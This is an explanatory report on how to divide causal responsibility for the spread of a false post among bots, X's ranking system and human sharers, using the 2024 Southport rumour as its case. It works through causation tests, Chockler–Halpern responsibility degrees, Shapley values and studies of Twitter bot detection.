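# Assigning causal responsibility among bots, recommender algorithms and human sharers

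## What are bots, ranking systems and human sharers, and how does a post travel between them?

When a false or harmful post reaches millions of people on social media, automated accounts (bots) may have pushed it, the platform's ranking system has chosen whom to show it to, and ordinary users have passed it on. Researchers try to estimate how much each contributed. They map who reposted whom, run experiments that reorder some users' feeds, audit platforms from outside and build simulations. Platforms and regulators want the answer because deleting bots and reordering the feed are separate remedies, and each leaves the other cause in place.

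### The path of one false post

On 29 July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a children's dance event in Southport, in north-west England. UK law barred the police from naming the suspect, who was 17. Within hours a false name, "Ali al-Shakati", was circulating on X, along with a claim that he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. Riots followed in several towns.

The earliest version that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) could find (*From rumours to riots*, 2024) came from one X user, who posted a screenshot of a LinkedIn post blaming a "migrant" and added the invented name. Channel3 Now, a self-described news outlet, then put the name in an article. Its X post went up at 5:51pm and drew nearly two million views before the outlet removed it, according to The Independent's *How lies and disinformation about Southport knife attack suspect led to riots*. The fact-checking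 charity Full Fact (2024) found that the account had fewer than 3,300 followers.

How X fills a feed helps reconcile those two numbers. The company published much of the code for its main "For You" feed in March 2023, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, treat that version as the one behind the 2024 posts they study. Each time a user opened the app, the system gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half from accounts the user followed and the rest from strangers. Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), a technical explainer on X's role in the riots, describes how strangers' posts were chosen. For example, people in the user's extended network had reacted to a post, or its topic resembled the user's interests.

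Next, a neural network estimated the chance that the user would reply, repost, like, click through to the author's profile or respond negatively to each candidate post. The system combined those estimates into one score and put the highest-scoring posts at the top. Researchers usually compare this method, called engagement-based ranking, with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

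X has since replaced most of the parts but kept the sequence. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) followed a post through the code X released in 2025. They found about 1,700 candidate posts, a 48-hour limit on their age, a model that predicts 15 kinds of reaction, and optional filters that remove posts flagged as spam or violent by Grok, X's language model. The release omits the prediction model and the settings that determine how much each predicted reaction counts, so outsiders can list the steps but cannot tell how strongly each one affects the result. The ranking model in the code X released in January 2026 is built on Grok's design, according to its documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm*.

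A user is exposed to a post once it appears on their screen, whether or not they read or believe it. Most people scroll past. Some react, and the ranking system treats their reactions as evidence about the post. In the 2023 code, a predicted reply raised a post's score far more than a predicted like. Amnesty International lists no separate category for replies that object, so a reply such as "the police say this name is false" apparently counted like any other. Blocking, muting and reporting counted against a post.

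Some users repost, which makes the post available to their own followers too. The tree of reposts from one original post is called a cascade. The Southport rumour travelled through accounts of very different sizes. ISD notes that End Wokeness, with 2.8 million followers, cited Channel3 Now. By 3pm on the day after the attack, more than 18,000 accounts had mentioned the false name over 30,000 times on X. That average of fewer than two mentions per account does not look like the work of a few bots posting constantly. But an average can hide a few such bots, and a large network of bots posting once each would produce a similarly low figure.

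The reactions then go back to the ranking system as data. X logs likes, replies and reposts, along with less visible signals such as opening a post, watching part of a video or visiting a profile. It uses these to find candidate posts and to score them, so a post that did well with its first viewers becomes a candidate for people who follow none of the accounts that shared it. The false name also appeared in X's "Trending in the UK" list. ISD found that TikTok's search box was still suggesting it about nine hours after the police had said it was wrong.

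Channel3 Now's two million views could have come from reposts by large accounts, from strangers' feeds, or from searches and trending lists, and a public view counter adds all of these together. Amnesty International faces the same difficulty with Tommy Robinson, a far-right activist whose posts drew over 580 million views in the two weeks after the attack. It argues that views so far above his follower count point to algorithmic distribution, but concedes that resharing between users and the heavier traffic of a crisis may explain some of them. Algorithmic distribution and resharing probably both contributed, and each increases the other, so dividing their joint effect is a separate problem.

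### Three contributors and the cases that blur them

A bot is an account whose posting is done wholly or mostly by software, though researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, collects definitions ranging from any automated account on a social network to "semi-automatic" agents that serve some purpose. A study that counts semi-automatic accounts as bots will find more bots in the same data than one that doesn't, and will probably attribute a larger share of the spread to them.

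Human sharers are people who pass content on by reposting, quoting or forwarding it. The ranking system is the recommender algorithm that chooses and orders the posts each user sees, but it has no account and shares nothing itself. Trending lists and search suggestions also influence which posts users see, though a study of the main feed will leave them out.

Galaz and Daume, in *How algorithms diffuse and amplify misinformation*, describe four simplified ways a post can spread. In the simplest, users share it through their own network. In another, an algorithm recommends it to people with similar interests. In a third, an emotional post draws more comments and reshares, which the recommender then picks up. In the fourth, bots deliberately share emotional material to start that process. Galaz and Daume describe the impact of bots as contested.

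Telling people from bots is harder than the definitions suggest. Older bots followed fixed scripts, but *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, describes newer ones that use language models to write personalised text that fits its context. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026), a study of conspiracy theories on X, reports that there is no established method for separating the most prolific human spreaders from the most prolific bots. Any published split between bots and people therefore includes the errors of the classifier that produced it.

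Several kinds of account sit near the line:

- **Part-time automation.** Some accounts, which researchers call cyborgs, switch between software and manual posting. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.1 million Twitter users in which such accounts typically belonged to genuine activists and public figures. A classifier may put the same account on different sides of the line in different weeks.
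- **People posting supplied text.** The same paper uses "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which real, verified people post messages that an AI system wrote for them. Every account is human, and the automation sits upstream of all of them.
- **Paid trolls.** A person who posts for a wage is not a bot, however mechanical the output. If several such accounts push the same content while appearing independent, they are coordinated accounts, a label that applies equally to groups of bots.
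- **AI agents.** Suppose a person hands an account to an AI agent. If the agent settles what to post and when, the account is a bot, even with an honest and named owner behind it. If the owner writes or approves each post, it is closer to a human account with a drafting tool. Outsiders usually cannot see which arrangement holds.

The line between the ranking system and people is also blurred, because staff write some of the ranking rules by hand. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying "Blue" subscribers by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. In the 2025 release those multipliers were absent or inactive, although subscriber status was still an input to the ranking model. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X changed its code again in July 2026 to favour posts from accounts that follow each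 other. A model learns from data how likely somebody is to reply, but the value given to a reply is, as Li and Gao put it, "a judgment made by the platform". Studies that attribute an effect to "the algorithm" usually don't separate the model's predictions from the platform's judgments.

The three-way split also leaves out the original author, who in this case attached a made-up name to a stranger's screenshot. It leaves out the operator of a campaign or an outlet, such as whoever ran Channel3 Now, whose earlier website ISD traced to an address in Pakistan. And it has no separate place for the platform's owners, who can change the ranking rules and also post. A dataset of reposts would count Elon Musk as one more human sharer, though he owns X and had its most followed account. He replied to a video of the riots that "civil war is inevitable". Amnesty International infers from the published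 code, without a measurement, that Musk's replies probably pushed the posts they answered further up other users' feeds. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, reports the complaint that Musk has increased his own reach, and questions whether publishing part of the code can settle it.

### What a study counts as spread

Studies of spread measure at least four things: how often accounts shared a post, how many screens it appeared on, how many people believed it, and what harm followed offline. The largest contributor can differ from one measure to the next. Suppose bots make 800 shares, each seen by 5 people, and humans make 200, each seen by 500. The ranking system shows the post to another 300,000 users who follow none of the sharers. Suppose also that 1 person in 50 believes the post when it comes from someone they follow, and 1 in 500 when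 it comes from a bot or a stranger. Bots then account for the most shares, the ranking system for the most views, and human sharers for the most believers.

| Contributor | Shares | Exposures | People who believed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 800 | 4,000 | 8 |
| Human sharers | 200 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Ranking system | 0 | 300,000 | 600 |

Bots account for 80% of the shares, the ranking system for about 74% of the exposures, and human sharers for about 77% of the belief. A headline reporting any one of these figures would be accurate. The ranking system has a zero in the table because it never shares anything. Counting shares by account type therefore cannot reveal its contribution, even if most of the humans who shared the post saw it only because the system showed it to them.

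Real counts are easy to misread in the same way. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), reports that false or unfounded claims about the Southport attacker drew 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August, and that users across social media saw the false name 420,000 times. The second figure cannot be a count of views, because ISD had already found a single post containing the name with more than 1.4 million views. It is more likely a count of posts or mentions. Neither figure measures belief. An impression is one appearance of a post on one screen, and the people who saw these posts included journalists, police officers and people correcting the rumour, as well as those who believed it.

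Offline harm also has causes outside the feed, so an actor's share of a post's impressions is a poor guide to how much it contributed to a riot. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that online activity, including amplification by recommendation algorithms, played a key part in driving the violence. It relied on testimony and written submissions, which can show that the rumour and the riots occurred together but not how large the riots would have been without the ranking. The same inquiry heard that rioters had coordinated in closed Telegram and WhatsApp groups, where the ranking of public feeds has little effect. It also cited another committee's finding that the lack of official information left a vacuum for the rumour to fill. Andrew Chadwick, a professor of political communication, told Full Fact that misinformation was important but belonged to "a very complicated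 mix of different ingredients".

### Labelling sources instead of claims

Fact-checking millions of posts one at a time is impractical, so most studies of how misinformation spreads rate the source instead. They take a list of websites that raters have judged unreliable and label every post that links to one of them as low-credibility content. Li and Gao give two reasons for this approach. The first is that there is no agreed definition of misinformation for individual claims. The second is that there is no verdict yet on a new post's claim, whereas the reputation of the website it links to is already known. In Southport, for example, the police did not confirm that the name was false until midday on the day after the attack.

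The method would still have missed the post that started the rumour, which was a screenshot with some text. It catches a post that links to an article on Channel3 Now only if the raters had already listed that small site. It also overcounts, because it treats an accurate story on a listed site as low-credibility, as well as a link that somebody posted to mock it. If bots mostly post links while influential people write their own text or upload video, source labels will capture the bots' part more fully than the humans'. The size of that bias will depend on the platform and the year.

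### Causing, deserving blame and breaking the law

Even a perfect measurement of who caused the spread would not settle who should be held responsible for it. On the simplest account, a thing is causally responsible for an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it, so a sorting rule can be causally responsible just as a person can. Moral responsibility also requires an agent who could have understood what they were doing and could have done otherwise. One witness told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that X was merely the message carrier, and asked whether anyone would have blamed the pigeons when pigeons carried messages. This comparison leaves out the people at X who chose how it sorts messages. They can be blamed for a careless choice, even though the software cannot. Legal responsibility depends on what a statute forbids and what a prosecutor can prove.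 Police arrested one X user over the Southport rumour, under an offence that requires the sender to know that the message is false, but the case ended without a charge for lack of evidence. Lucy Connolly, who had fewer than 9,000 followers, posted a call to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers. The post drew 310,000 views, and a court sentenced her to 31 months in prison for stirring up racial hatred. The false claims about the attacker drew 500 times as many impressions, but the committee heard that the UK's Online Safety Act would not have covered them even if it had been fully in force.

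## How can one outcome be divided among causes that depend on each other?

The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have been different without the supposed cause. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. It compares what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had responded to the change. The test works well when an outcome has a single cause, but with several causes it can fail in two opposite ways.

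In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) describes a forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the wood is dry enough for either to start a fire, the forest would still have burned if only one had happened. In this case, called overdetermination, neither passes the but-for test, so the fire seems to have no cause. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, a case called joint necessity, each passes the test and counts as a cause of the whole fire.

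Suppose a bot network and a celebrity post the same rumour to the same audience. Removing either one alone would not change the rumour's reach. Now suppose the bots have no followers, but their likes raise the rumour's score and the ranking system puts it in strangers' feeds. Either deleting the bots or switching off the ranking would prevent all of that spread.

Legal scholars have tried to repair the test, and Halpern considers Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", the best worked-out attempt. An event is a cause if it belongs to a group of events that all happened and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. In the dry forest, the lightning and the match each form such a group alone, so both are causes. Halpern objects that the test does not define "enough". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and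 David shoots her dead before the poison acts. Poisoning and drinking seem enough to kill, so by the test Claire caused a death in which the poison played no part. Feeds probably produce such cases often, since a user who saw a rumour from a friend at six o'clock might otherwise have seen it from a bot at seven.

### Degree of responsibility and degree of blame

The but-for and NESS tests give only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace that with a number between 0 and 1. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the cause becomes decisive. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so each of those voters has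 degree 1. The lightning and the match each have degree 1/2 in the dry forest and degree 1 in the wet forest.

These numbers need not add up to 1. Eleven voters with 1/6 each total 11/6, and six voters with 1 each total 6. The measure describes how close a cause came to being decisive, not its share of the outcome. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that it matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. Halpern cites later work arguing that people also consider how many different ways an act could become decisive.

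An agent's degree of blame is the agent's expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle, nobody knows which, holds a live bullet, the marksman with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. Blame for a repost can be calculated the same way if a rumour trends once enough accounts repost it. A user might think there is a 90% chance that reposts will exceed the threshold by 99, which would make the user's degree of responsibility 1/100, and a 10% chance that reposts will only just reach the threshold, which would make it 1. The user's degree of blame is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.11.

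Chockler and Halpern leave open whose beliefs should determine blame. A doctor who did not know that a drug was dangerous for patients with high blood pressure has no blame judged by her own beliefs, but a good deal judged by the beliefs she would have had if she had checked. They also leave out intention and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which moral blame seems to require.

Measures of blame that consider one person at a time work poorly for crowds. Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish die out if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too, and stopping alone would have changed nothing. An earlier definition counts only how much one person could have changed the odds and at what cost, so it gives every fisherman almost no blame. Friedenberg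 and Halpern therefore assess the group's blame first, allowing for how hard it would have been to coordinate, and then divide it among the members. If their approach applies to rumours, thousands of strangers who repost one would bear little blame because they had no practical way to agree to stop, while a single operator running coordinated accounts would bear more.

Halpern calls the formula for degree of responsibility "admittedly a naive definition", and suggests that some changes might need to count for more than others. Whether something is a cause also depends on the options that the model allows, both under the definition of causation behind the formula and under the NESS test. In an example that Halpern takes from Wright, two factories discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first factory could only discharge 0 or 15 units, the second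 factory's discharge is not a cause. If the first factory could have discharged any amount, the second factory's discharge is a cause, because its 13 units would have been decisive had the first discharged, say, 4. A ranking system is more like the second case, because engineers can lower the value of a reply without switching ranking off. A model that treats ranking as either on or off may therefore leave out causes that a finer model would include.

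### A worked example with three causes

Suppose a false post reaches 100,000 screens with help from bots (B), engagement-based ranking (R) and human resharing (H). Removing B means the platform deletes the bots, removing R means users see a chronological feed, and removing H means no human reposts it. The invented figures below give the exposures, in thousands, for every combination of the three.

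| Causes present | Exposures (thousands) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| B | 12 |
| R | 15 |
| H | 30 |
| B and R | 25 |
| B and H | 40 |
| R and H | 60 |
| B, R and H | 100 |

Even with none of the three, 10,000 exposures come from the author's own followers. The three causes together therefore have 90,000 exposures to explain.

The degree of responsibility applies to a yes-or-no outcome, so using it for exposure requires a threshold, and the result depends on which one is chosen. If the outcome is that the post passed 20,000 exposures, each cause has degree 1/2, because each becomes decisive once one other is removed. At 50,000, ranking and human resharing have degree 1 and bots have degree 0, since adding bots never lifts a combination from below 50,000 to above it. At 70,000, all three have degree 1. Dividing a quantity like exposure requires a measure that applies to the quantity itself.

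One such measure is the removal effect, which is how much the outcome falls when one contributor is removed and the others remain. Removing bots cuts exposures from 100 to 60, an effect of 40. Removing ranking cuts them to 40, an effect of 60, and removing human resharing cuts them to 25, an effect of 75. These effects add up to 175, nearly twice the 90 exposures to be explained, because an exposure often depends on two or three of the causes and is counted in the removal effect of each.

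Measuring each cause acting alone has the opposite fault, because the effects add up to too little. Bots alone raise exposures from 10,000 to 12,000, ranking alone to 15,000 and human resharing alone to 30,000. These increases total 27,000, and the other 63,000 added exposures appear only when causes combine. A newspaper could therefore accurately report that bots add just 2,000 exposures, even though deleting them would prevent 40,000.

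The Shapley value is a compromise between these extremes. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players in a game. It is the effect a contributor adds, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join. Three contributors can join in six orders, and the calculation for bots is as follows.

| Order of joining | Before bots join | After bots join | Bots add |
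|---|---|---|---|
| B, R, H | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| B, H, R | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| R, B, H | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| H, B, R | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| R, H, B | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| H, R, B | 60 | 100 | 40 |

The last column adds up to 104, which divided by 6 is 17.3. The textbook formula gives the same result, with each group of s earlier arrivals, out of n players, weighted by s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining after one particular player and 1/3 for joining last. The six additions for ranking are 5, 5, 13, 30, 60 and 60, which average 28.8. The six for human resharing are 20, 20, 28, 45, 75 and 75, which average 43.8.

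| Cause | Alone | Removal effect | Shapley value | Share of the 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 2 | 40 | 17.3 | 19% |
| Ranking | 5 | 60 | 28.8 | 32% |
| Human resharing | 20 | 75 | 43.8 | 49% |
| Total | 27 | 175 | 90 | 100% |

The Shapley value can distinguish between players who have the same degree of responsibility. In an example from *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), player 3 can bring about an outcome with either player 1 or player 2. All three players have degree of responsibility 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both winning pairs. The Shapley values are 2/3 for player 3 and 1/6 for each of the others. However, according to the same work, the degree of responsibility is meant to be comparable across models, whereas a Shapley-style value only ranks players within one model. If bots have a 19% share of one rumour and a 30% share of another, they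 did not necessarily contribute more to the second, because the two models may contain different players.

Only the last row of the table describes what happened, so researchers have to estimate the other seven from experiments or simulations. A table for ten causes would have 1,024 rows.

### Does a fair split of a payoff carry over to causes?

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule satisfying four axioms, or basic requirements:

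- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the total. In the form given by *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), that total is the outcome with every player minus the outcome with none, here 100 − 10.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- **Linearity.** If two games are added together, each player's shares are added too.
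- **Null player.** A player who never adds anything receives nothing.

Shapley's 1953 axioms differed somewhat from the four used today, as *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes, but both sets single out the same rule. The proof that only this rule satisfies the axioms does not show whether the axioms hold for causes.

Efficiency is the hardest axiom to justify for causes. Shares of a payment must sum to the total because all the money is paid out and none of it is paid twice, but shares of causal responsibility need not. In the wet forest, the match and the lightning are each responsible for the whole fire, so their shares correctly total 200%. Whether to insist on efficiency depends on the purpose. A court splitting damages between a bot operator and a platform needs shares that sum to the total. A regulator deciding whether to order the deletion of the bots needs the removal effect of 40, and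 would underestimate the benefit by more than half if it used the Shapley value of 17.3.

Symmetry is reasonable for causes that differ only in name, but doubtful if some orders of joining make no causal sense. If bots always post before anyone can reshare, one could keep only the orders in which bots join first. The shares then become 2 for bots, 36.5 for ranking and 51.5 for human resharing. Some versions of the Shapley value restrict the orders in this way. The standard version can still be defended because the orders are a way of averaging over the eight worlds in the table, and a world with ranking and resharing but no bots is possible regardless of who posts first.

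Linearity, the rule that a contributor's shares add across outcomes, is reasonable when the outcome is a count. If one post gets 100,000 exposures and another gets 50,000, a contributor's share of the 150,000 should be the sum of its shares of each. The rule can fail for outcomes joined by "or". *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two cars that will certainly either crash or pass each other safely. Each driver can have some responsibility for passing safely, but nobody can be responsible for "crash or pass", because it was bound to happen. Mu and Najib prove that responsibility for "A or B" never exceeds the sum of the responsibilities for A and for B, and equals that sum only under extra conditions.

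The null-player axiom, though it looks the safest, does not guarantee zero credit for a cause that had no effect. If a friend's post reached a user at six and a bot's post would have reached the same user at seven, either post alone was enough to expose the user. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, even though the bot's post had no effect. The bot is not a null player, because its post would have exposed the user if the friend had not posted. To give the bot zero, the model has to record whose post arrived first.

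In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) raise a different problem, about incentives. They study creators who can reach the same result by several routes, such as writing new code or building on somebody else's library. Efficiency and additivity (linearity for sums, which they call "harder to defend" than the other axioms) together force credit to depend only on the route taken. Suppose one route is worth 1 but rests entirely on another person's earlier work, while a second is worth almost nothing but is all the creator's own. If null players also get nothing, the creator gets no credit for the first route and a little for the second, and so has an incentive to choose the worse one. Blame would work the same way. Suppose a platform can choose between a design that spreads a rumour to 50,000 screens, all because of its ranking, and one that spreads it to 100,000, of which 30,000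 are attributed to its ranking. To minimise its share of the blame, the platform would choose the second design and double the spread.

### What replaces a missing cause, and what counts as one cause

Removing a cause means replacing it with something else, and the choice of replacement affects the split. The worked example replaced engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. Suppose the replacement is instead a ranking system that demotes posts from unreliable sources. The four rows that include engagement-based ranking stay the same. The other four fall to 4 with no causes, 5 with bots alone, 12 with human resharing alone and 16 with both. The Shapley values are now 16 for bots, 43 for ranking and 37 for human resharing. Ranking has moved from second place to first, although the post still reached 100,000 screens and everyone behaved the same way.

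Mu and Najib build this choice into their definition. They model several agents who act at once in a setting partly governed by chance, and they calculate each agent's responsibility for a bad outcome as a Shapley value. When a group of agents keeps to what it actually did, they assume that everyone else does whatever would make the outcome least likely. In their example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both had braked, 0.6 if only the second had braked, and 0.2 if only the first had braked.

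The first car's responsibility is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. The second car's is the average of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6, which is 0.24. Together they make 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. The first car's share is larger because its brakes would probably have worked. This method would compare a platform with the safest ranking it could have used, and the better its tools for limiting rumours, the larger its share for not using them. That baseline suits a study of what the platform should have prevented, while a chronological feed suits a study of what engagement-based ranking added. A study that doesn't state its baseline answers neither question clearly.

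Treating one cause as background also changes the split. Halpern notes that people rarely list oxygen among the causes of a fire, because it is normally there. Someone might say the same of human resharing, since social networks are built for it. If resharing is always on, exposures start at 30, bots and ranking share the remaining 70, and their Shapley values are 25 and 45 instead of 17.3 and 28.8.

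An analyst can count a thousand bots as one player in the calculation or as a thousand separate players, and the result depends on how the bots work together.

| How the bots enter | Bots in total | Ranking | Human resharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player | 17.3 | 28.8 | 43.8 |
| 1,000 players, each supplying a thousandth of the effect | 17.3 | 28.8 | 43.8 |
| 1,000 players, any one of them enough for the full effect | about 2 | about 36.5 | about 51.5 |
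| 1,000 players, all of them needed for any effect | about 40 | about 17.5 | about 32.5 |

If any one of the thousand bots is enough to produce the bots' effect, the first to join adds all of it. In a random order, that bot almost always joins before ranking and human resharing, when bots add only 2. If all thousand are needed, the last to join adds the whole effect, almost always after ranking and human resharing, when bots add 40. The bots' share can therefore vary twentyfold with no change in what the bots did.

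Grouping accounts by who controls them seems the most defensible choice, because one operator can switch off a whole network with one decision. But outsiders often cannot tell which accounts share an operator.

### Dividing credit across a real network

The calculations so far treat each cause as a single block. *Efficient Shapley-Based Influence Attribution in Social Networks* (Shen, Gilad and Roy, 2026) calculates Shapley values for individual accounts, using the independent cascade model, a standard model of how things spread between people. In this model, each link from one user to another has a probability. Some users, called seeds, start out active, meaning they have already taken up the message. Every newly active user gets one chance to activate each inactive user they link to, with the probability on that link. The process ends when nobody new becomes active. In the Shapley calculation,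 the seeds are the players, and the payoff is the expected number of other users they activate.

If a user follows two seeds that independently activate the user with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, together the seeds activate the user with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The first seed adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The second seed adds 0.2 or 0.1, so its Shapley value is 0.15.

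If the message travels only one step, from seeds to their direct contacts, each user can be handled separately in this way and the results added up, because of linearity. Shen and colleagues found an exact method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of users and at most the cube of the number of seeds. With 20 seeds on a Facebook network, it took 0.004 seconds, while trying every order took more than ten hours. With a million seeds on a network of 4.8 million users, it took about seven minutes.

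Calculating Shapley values to divide a cascade's expected reach among its seeds is #P-hard when the cascade runs for two or more steps, and real cascades often run well beyond two. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Shen and colleagues proved that a fast method for calculating these Shapley values would also solve those counting problems quickly. The expected two-step reach of a set of seeds is easy to calculate, so the difficulty lies in dividing that reach among them.

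Shen and colleagues therefore developed two approximations. The first settles every chance event in advance, which leaves a fixed network, and finds which seeds can reach each user. If k seeds can reach a user, each gets 1/k of the credit for that user, because each is equally likely to come first in a random order. The method averages the results over thousands of such networks. The second picks users at random and traces the links backwards to the seeds that could have reached them. On networks of about 4,000 and 81,000 users, both stayed within 4% of the reference values, while the usual method of sampling random orders differed from them by up to 68%. The reference values came from a more precise run of the backward method, because exact values were too hard to compute.

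Shapley values differ from common simple measures of an account's influence. Among the ten members of the US Congress with the most outgoing links on Twitter, Steve Scalise ranked fifth by number of links but first by Shapley value. Chuck Schumer ranked fourth by links but seventh by Shapley value, because his audience overlapped heavily with the others'. Researchers have also applied the Shapley value to Russian troll accounts.

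Under the 1/k rule, credit depends on how the causes are grouped. Suppose a thousand bots and one human can each reach the same user. If the bots count as one player, they get half the credit. If they count as a thousand players, they get 1,000/1,001 of it and the human gets almost none. Splitting up redundant bots had the opposite effect in the earlier table, where it reduced their share to about 2. Those bots were worth more once the other causes were present, so joining early earned them little. Here the bots and the human are substitutes, so whoever joins first gets all the credit.

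This also shows why the model alone cannot divide responsibility among bots, ranking and people. In each simulated network, one seed is enough to reach a user, so seeds can overdetermine an outcome but are never jointly necessary. The ranking system is not one of the players. It could enter through the link probabilities, by making some posts more likely to be seen, but someone would have to estimate those probabilities with and without it. Shen and colleagues used probabilities learned from real interactions only for the Congress network. For the others, they set each probability by a standard formula based on how many accounts link to the user.

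### Responsibility for one post and contribution to an average

Shen and colleagues calculate, before anything has spread, what seeds can be expected to contribute. But an inquiry into a riot starts from one post that has already spread. In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), a survey of causal methods in computer science, Baier, Funke and colleagues call the first forward responsibility and the second backward responsibility. The same system can yield very different values for the two.

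Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022), in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, give an example in which the input that matters most on average has no responsibility for a particular outcome. A computer system crashes when its load reaches 0.9. Three inputs, each on half the time, add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 to the load. Input 3 can therefore crash the system by itself, but inputs 1 and 2 can do it only together. On average, switching input 3 on raises the chance of a crash from 25% to 100%, while switching input 1 on raises it from 50% to 75%. But when a crash happens with inputs 1 and 2 on and input 3 off, inputs 1 and 2 share the responsibility equally and input 3 has none.

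Sharma and colleagues designed their method for single events of this kind. It compares an observed value with a reference value, such as the same measure a week earlier, and splits the difference with a Shapley calculation. They used it to explain unusual days in a search engine's advertising system, where they had six months of logs and knew how the system's parts fitted together. Some of the change between two days is noise that can't be attributed to any input, so the shares may not add up to the whole change. Staff at a social media platform might be able to do something similar for a rumour, but outside researchers rarely have the logs.

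Most experiments on ranking estimate an average effect by comparing many users with and without engagement-based ranking, over all the posts those users saw. If such an experiment found that ranking adds 5% to exposure to low-credibility content, ranking might still account for nearly all of one rumour's views and none of another's. The average would help a regulator choose a rule for all posts, but it could not show how many of the two million views of Channel3 Now's post came from X's ranking.

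## How much of the spread is due to bots?

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), a study of Twitter (now X), concluded that people, more than bots, explain why false news travels further than true news. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018), also a study of Twitter, concluded that bots played a key role, because a small number of likely bots had posted about a third of the tweets linking to low-credibility articles. The findings are compatible, though they seem opposed, because the first concerns the gap between true and false news and the second concerns bots' share of the total. Neither study measured how much less would have spread without the bots.

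### Two studies of Twitter

Vosoughi and colleagues studied claims that circulated on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 and that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. They found replies that linked to a fact-checker's website, traced each reply to the tweet it answered, and collected the retweets of that tweet. This gave them about 126,000 cascades, which according to Science News came from some 2,400 stories. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the largest 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, after allowing for the original poster's followers, activity and account age.

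To check whether bots were behind this gap, they measured the spread with and without the accounts that a detection program flagged as automated. The bots sped up true and false news by roughly the same amount. The gap also remained when they deleted every cascade that a bot had started, switched to a second detector, or made the detector stricter or more lenient.

Suppose that without bots a true story reaches 1,000 people and a false one reaches 1,700, and that bots raise both figures by half, to 1,500 and 2,550. The false story reaches 1.7 times as many people either way, so bots do not explain this ratio. They still account for a third of all the people reached. The gap between the stories also grows from 700 to 1,050 people, so whether bots helped both equally depends on whether one compares ratios or differences.

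Shao and colleagues estimated bots' overall share of low-credibility content. They took 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations had listed as unreliable, and collected all 13.6 million public tweets that linked to those sites' articles between May 2016 and March 2017. They then scored a random sample of the accounts that had posted the links and classified 6% as likely bots. Those accounts had posted 31% of the tweets and shared 34% of the articles. If the sample contained 915 accounts, as it appears to have, this best-known estimate of bots' share is based on about 55 likely bots.

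Shao and colleagues say their findings complement those of Vosoughi and colleagues. They point out that most low-credibility articles are never fact-checked, so a sample of fact-checked claims covers only a small part of the material. They also argue that the earlier analysis overlooked how bots can help an article spread by resharing a link that a human posted first.

### How often bot detectors are wrong

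Both studies relied on Botometer (originally called BotOrNot), a detector that Shao and colleagues' own laboratory at Indiana University had helped to build. Its builders trained it on tens of thousands of accounts already labelled human or bot. To score a new account, Botometer collects up to 200 of its recent tweets and up to 100 tweets that mention it, and calculates more than a thousand measurements of such things as when the account posts, whom it is connected to and what sort of language it uses. The score is a number between 0 and 1, so researchers who need a yes-or-no answer have to choose a cut-off. Shao and colleagues chose 0.5, while other researchers have chosen 0.43 or 0.76.

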